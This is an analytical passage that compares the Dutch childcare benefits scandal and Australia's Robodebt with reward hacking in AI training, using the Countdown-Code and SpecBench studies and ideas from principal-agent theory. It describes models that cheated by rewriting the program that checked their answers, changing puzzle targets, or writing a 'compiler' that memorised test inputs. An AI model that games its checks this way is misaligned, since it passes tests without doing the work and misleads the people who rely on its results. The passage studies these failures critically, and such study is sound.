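The *adversarial* variant involves a second party with goals of its own. In the usual story of the cobra effect, which may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Manheim and Garrabrant call the party that sets the measure the regulator and the party that responds to it the agent. In their model of this effect, the agent raises the measure by changing some factor that the regulator had ignored or assumed to be constant.

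This describes the Dutch episode of 2018 well. The business case had assumed an average childcare advance of €4,000. When the yield fell short, managers sent staff to check allowances above €20,000. Nobody needed to be hostile or dishonest, because the ministries had set a total without specifying which families it would come from.

### Two measured cases of reward hacking

Researchers can rarely measure reward hacking precisely, because if they had an easy way to measure the true goal, they would train on that instead. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using an arithmetic game in which the player must combine all the given numbers to reach a target. The researchers turned the game into a programming exercise with two files. One contained the numbers, the target and a blank space for the answer, and the other contained the program that checked the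 answer. The model could change both files, and it earned the reward whenever the checking program reported success. The researchers also tested each answer against the original puzzle, but did not use that result in training.

Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, two learned to cheat and the other six got better at the puzzles. The researchers then had models imitate 15,599 sample solutions from a stronger model before reinforcement learning. About 1.2 per cent of the samples, fewer than 200, involved cheating. The usual quality filter hadn't removed them because it kept every sample that passed the checking program.

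After this, several models that had not cheated before learned to do so within about 100 training steps. One of them cheated on 96.3 per cent of the puzzles in the final test, always by altering the checking program. A smaller model that had learned to cheat without examples instead changed the target to a number it could reach. Some models began cheating on puzzles they had previously been able to solve correctly.

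The experiment also shows that a flawed reward and a loophole do not always lead a model to cheat. Six of the eight models had both but did not cheat before their training included examples of cheating, and some still did not cheat afterward. Robodebt's designers likewise did not have to invent income averaging, because the department already allowed it as a last resort.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar gap in AI agents that write whole programs. Its 30 tasks ranged from a data-reading program of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. Agents could run a visible set of tests, which checked one feature at a time, and revise their code according to the results. A hidden set checked whether the features worked together, as the written instructions also required. The researchers defined the reward hacking gap as the visible pass rate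 minus the hidden one.

Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests. On programs of under 10,000 lines, the largest gap between the pass rates on visible and hidden tests was 21 percentage points. On programs of more than 25,000 lines, it reached 100 points, meaning the code passed every visible test and failed every hidden one. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. Giving the agents more time to search did not reliably close the gap, and in several set-ups the worst gaps grew.

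Zhao and colleagues' definition is broad, because an agent that builds each feature properly but fails to connect them also produces a gap. Weaker models had larger gaps, which suggests that the gap partly reflects a lack of skill. The memorised test inputs are much better evidence of hacking, since nobody would write a program that way to do the actual job.

### The software as the misaligned AI

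The most common version of the comparison treats the software in the scandals as an AI with the wrong goal. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) list the Dutch scandal among AI systems whose goals arguably differed from the intended ones, and write that the AI "presumably optimised for flagging applicants" with features related to nationality and income. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) had already said that AI systems clearly played a central role in the harm, and *AI Debris* (2026) describes a self-learning algorithm and presents the cabinet's resignation as a consequence of algorithmic failure. A commentary published by Crikey similarly describes Robodebt as a program deployed with the goal of "optimising for the detection of non-compliance".

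Chin and colleagues confuse the Dutch model's inputs with what its training rewarded. Nationality and income were inputs, but the fitting procedure scored the model on how well it reproduced staff's earlier marks. If staff had marked the same applications differently, the same procedure could have given nationality no weight. The word "presumably" in Chin and colleagues' sentence indicates that they were inferring a goal from the pattern of people selected. Such a pattern can come from the training data, the choice of inputs, or a separate rule such as the high-allowance selection.

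There is still a real parallel with AI training, because developers can also choose the wrong target. The Benefits Office wanted to find incorrect applications but trained its model on officials' verdicts, which were not the same thing. Bengio and colleagues use the term *goal misspecification* for a training objective that fails to capture what the designers want.

Bengio and colleagues also describe *goal misgeneralization*, in which the objective is right but the model learns a different goal that happened to coincide with it during training. In a well-known experiment, a program learned to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the program still ran to the end instead of to the coin. The Dutch model may have had a loosely similar problem in its later years, when it was still ranking new applications by patterns from old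 ones. But the game program controlled where it went, whereas the risk model only ranked applications and staff did everything else.

The Dutch model lacked the kind of search that finds unplanned ways of scoring well. It could not alter the labels it learned from the way the models in *Countdown-Code* altered their checking program. Robodebt's calculation had no training data. Crikey's description fits the Australian scheme as a whole better than its code, which contained a fixed division and no score for detecting more non-compliance.

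Chin and colleagues could have described the scandal more accurately by applying a distinction they make in the same paper, between the party that sets goals and the system it uses to reach them. They discuss the *Challenger* disaster of 1986, in which a rubber seal failed on a cold morning and the space shuttle exploded. They argue that asking only which part failed leads to the seal, while asking why it failed also leads to the pressure at NASA to launch 24 flights a year. In the Dutch case, they could have treated the risk model as the part that failed, like the seal, and the yield target as part of the institutional pressure, like the launch schedule.

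### The agency as the trained model

The comparison works better if the agency takes the place of the AI and the budget target that of the reward. The idea that an organisation can behave like a misaligned AI is common in the field. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) notes that economists and lawyers call the same difficulty the principal-agent problem, in which one party delegates a task to another that may not act in its interests. Bengio and colleagues compare reward hacking to a corporation that treats profit as its reward and looks for legal loopholes, for example by employing lawyers to avoid tax.

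| | AI model in training | Benefits Office | Human Services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Reward for each answer | Reported yield, measured against a target | Mostly forecast savings |
| Who produces the score | A program or a reward model | The office, reporting to the ministries | The department, with comments from others |
| Occasions to adjust | Hundreds or thousands of updates | Regular reports and a yearly total | About five annual budgets |
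| What changes | Numbers inside the model | Whom staff check and where they work | The design and description of the scheme |

The Dutch agency fits the comparison more closely. It measured the yield and reported it to the ministries, and managers changed their selections when the yield fell short. The yield also stopped tracking the goal, much as a flawed reward does. At first a higher yield meant the agency was catching more wrong payments, but later the yield fell when parents made fewer mistakes.

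Human Services responded mostly to numbers it had calculated itself. This resembles what Bengio and colleagues call *reward tampering*, in which an AI takes control of the mechanism that produces its reward. One of their examples is a trained bear that realises it can take the fish from the trainer's hand. The resemblance is partial because Human Services did not control how others judged its figures. Social Services disputed the estimate, and Finance did not support the measure. But a department has more influence over its score when ministers judge its proposal by the department's own forecast than when it has to wait for the money to arrive.

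The number of rounds is a bigger difference. In *Countdown-Code*, the models took about 100 steps to learn to exploit a loophole that they had already seen examples of. Neither agency had close to 100 budget rounds. If officials had learned only by trying things at random and repeating what worked, they would have learned very little from a handful of yearly results.

However, people can work out in advance what will score well. Van de Bospoort could see without thousands of trials that refusing an allowance of €20,000 adds more to the yield than refusing one of €4,000. In this respect the office was more like the agents in *SpecBench*, which could already program and had access to the tests they had to pass, than like a model at the start of training. The comparison with training therefore exaggerates how much the agencies learned from feedback and understates how much their officials could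 plan.

Training and budget targets also change behavior in different ways. A training update alters the model itself, while a budget target changes what officials have reason to do but leaves their knowledge and opinions the same. An agency would more closely resemble training if it hired, promoted and kept people according to the yield they produced. The Dutch review teams faced some pressure of this sort, because the office might have lost the funding for the teams if they missed the target. But Van de Bospoort disliked the target both before and after she met it, so working towards it had evidently not made her value the yield for its own sake.

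Officials also understood the gap between the score and the goal. Mason and Whitecross explained in writing or by telephone why averaging could not establish a debt. Managers at the Benefits Office knew that they were doing extra checks to meet the target. They could have refused, or at least told the ministries that the number was unrealistic and accepted the consequences, which is the lesson Veld later drew from the Appelbloesem case.

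If a model in training declines to use a loophole and fails the task, it earns a low reward, and the next update makes declining less likely. An official who refuses may lose an argument or a promotion, but the refusal stays on record, and colleagues can take it up later. Robodebt ended partly because doubts about the scheme remained in files and in people's memories until a lawyer with enough authority confirmed them.

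AI models, like officials, can have information about their true goals. The models in *Countdown-Code* received the full puzzle, including the true goal that the reward ignored. The stronger model that supplied the sample solutions sometimes cheated when it could not find a correct answer. The officials differ from these models in that other people could ask them for reasons and hold them responsible. The National Anti-Corruption Commission could find that Withnell had intentionally misled his colleagues, but it would make little sense to reach that finding about a model's weights.

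The two cases are more alike in the role of habit. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested leading coding models on unfamiliar problems whose answers they could not look up. Nearly all still tried to retrieve an answer instead of working it out, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui interprets this as a shortcut the models had learned in earlier training, where it had worked. Priergaard describes a similar habit in Canberra, where officials had added compliance measures for so many years that they no longer asked whether to add another. In both cases, past rewards could explain behaviour that made little sense under present conditions.

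### Neglect as another explanation

The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) give a different account, in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, of what happens when an organisation rewards one part of a job. Most workers have several duties, some easy to measure and others not. Paying for the measurable ones makes people work harder at them but draws attention away from the rest. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time on curiosity or clear writing. A factory worker paid by the piece may produce more and look after the machines less.

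This can happen even if the measure is accurate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an hour spent checking applications prevents €1,000 in wrong payments, while an hour spent on objections corrects €1,500 in wrongful demands. If the ministries count only the first sum, a manager with a target to meet will move staff from objections to checks. The reported yield will be correct, but each hour moved will result in a net loss of €500.

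Neglect is a good explanation for why Dutch objections waited in 2018. It doesn't assume a search for loopholes, and it would apply even to an office whose checks were all fair. Neglect could also explain part of Robodebt, since collecting payslips took time and produced no savings by itself.

But it does not explain why Withnell resisted leaving people out. Whitecross's narrower scheme covered fewer people, so it would have given Human Services less work. A department that was only trying to avoid unrewarded work might have welcomed that, but Withnell objected that the scheme would no longer reach its total. This is closer to Goodhart's law than to neglect, because the method did not separate real overpayments from false ones, and so including those people raised the estimate.

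The two explanations overlap, since Holmstrom and Milgrom's general model allows for workers who improve their results by doing things the employer never wanted, such as manipulating accounts. Their approach gives more specific advice about organisations. They show that a fixed wage can be the best arrangement even when good measures are available and workers respond strongly to incentives. The stronger the reward for one task, the more it harms any competing task that nobody can measure well.

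Secure funding that did not depend on the yield would have been the Dutch review teams' equivalent of a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend putting easily measured and hard-to-measure tasks into separate jobs. The Benefits Office already had a separate objections department, but managers could move its staff to checks when needed. A rule against such transfers would have protected the parents waiting for a decision.

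Reinforcement learning cannot use a fixed wage. If all eight answers in the earlier example received the same reward, none would be above average, and the procedure would have nothing to reinforce. Developers can weaken the incentive by penalising the model for moving too far from its starting point or by stopping early. In the medical run in *Rubric Dropout*, stopping at step 240 would have avoided the later decline. But developers could have known to stop then only by tracking the more trustworthy score, because the proxy was still rising.

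### Contracts with gaps

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield argue that a misspecified reward has the same structure as an incomplete contract. A complete contract would state what each party must do in every possible situation. Nobody can write one, because there are too many situations and some things people care about are hard to put into words or prove in court. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies this argument to language models. A complete reward function would give the right score to every possible answer to every possible request, and nobody can write one of those either.

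People manage with incomplete contracts because laws, customs and shared expectations fill many of the gaps. If a shop owner pays someone to deliver as many parcels as possible, the contract doesn't have to include a rule about stopping at red lights. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI research should look for ways to give machines access to these laws, customs and expectations, so that they can work out what an instruction leaves out.

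Savings targets have the same kind of gap. The A$1.2 billion figure did not include the requirement that every debt be lawful, and did not need to, because social security law already imposed it. An official who knew only the savings estimate might have made an innocent mistake, but these officials had access to the legal requirements, and some of their colleagues had pointed them out. Some of the officials set the legal objection aside, and Withnell misled the people who had raised it, so better access to rules would not have solved the problem.

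The Dutch case raises another difficulty because the accepted reading of the law was the all-or-nothing rule. An agent that followed it would have demanded €9,000 from someone who owed €450. Laws and customs can make an incomplete instruction safer, but only if they are reasonable and someone can correct them when they are not.

### The government as the developer

Ministers and budget officials were in a similar position to an AI developer, who chooses what to reward and decides whether to keep a model that behaves badly. The Dutch coalition chose the €180 million, the ministries made the tax administration promise to cover a shortfall in the later business case, and the Australian government booked savings from a method that its own experts had said was unlawful. Comparing the government to the developer focuses on these choices, which the comparison with the software leaves out.

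The comparison also suggests where to look for a repair. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model whose reward rose to about 0.50 while its accuracy on new questions fell from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent. Doubling its maximum output length did not help, because the problem was the structure of the reward. Australian officials similarly changed the letters, added phone calls and renamed the scheme, but the averaging and the savings estimate remained. The Dutch office improved its website and data while the ministries kept the same yield target.

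The comparison is weaker if the agency did what the government wanted. Developers who discover reward hacking are usually disappointed, because the high score has not given them the product they wanted. But if ministers wanted savings and a reputation for toughness, an agency that promised both was doing what they asked. Graycar and Masters go further and argue that the Australian process was malign and meant, directly or collaterally, to harm and stigmatise people on benefits, which would make the agency obedient rather than misaligned.

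The documents support a milder reading. Morrison and Payne asked about integrity, savings and the need for legislation, and none of the papers from 2014 and 2015 lists harm as an aim. Ministers wanted several things, including lawful payments, a smaller deficit and public credit for stopping fraud, but they pressed much harder for some than for others. They pressed hardest for savings, and Robodebt cost more than twice what it saved, so the agency did not simply give the government what it wanted.

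Ministers also had their own targets. They needed to reduce deficits and win elections, and a coalition agreement or a budget committee gave them sums to reach. An AI company is in much the same position when it chooses a reward partly because investors or customers expect quick results. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give the example of online platforms that have trained their recommendation systems to increase clicks and viewing time. Those measures are quite good proxies for advertising revenue but may be poor ones for what users would want on reflection, so whether such a system is misaligned depends on whose goal it is judged against.

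In principle, the law settles whose goal counts for an agency that pays benefits, because it entitles people to certain payments even if a minister would rather save the money. A government still needs a way to find out when its target has diverged from that goal. Zhao and colleagues could detect the gap in their agents' work because they had written tests that the agents never saw. The *Deep Reinforcement Learning* textbook likewise advises developers to judge a finished system by human assessments that were not used in its training.

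A government could do the same by taking a random sample of an agency's decisions and having people whose funding does not depend on how much the agency recovers work out what each person really owed. This would cost far less than investigating every case, and it would count false debts as well as missed ones. The sample would have to include people who never replied or appealed, since they were the most likely to be left with a false debt. Australia's tribunals provided a partial version of this check, but the department ignored what their rulings implied about its method.
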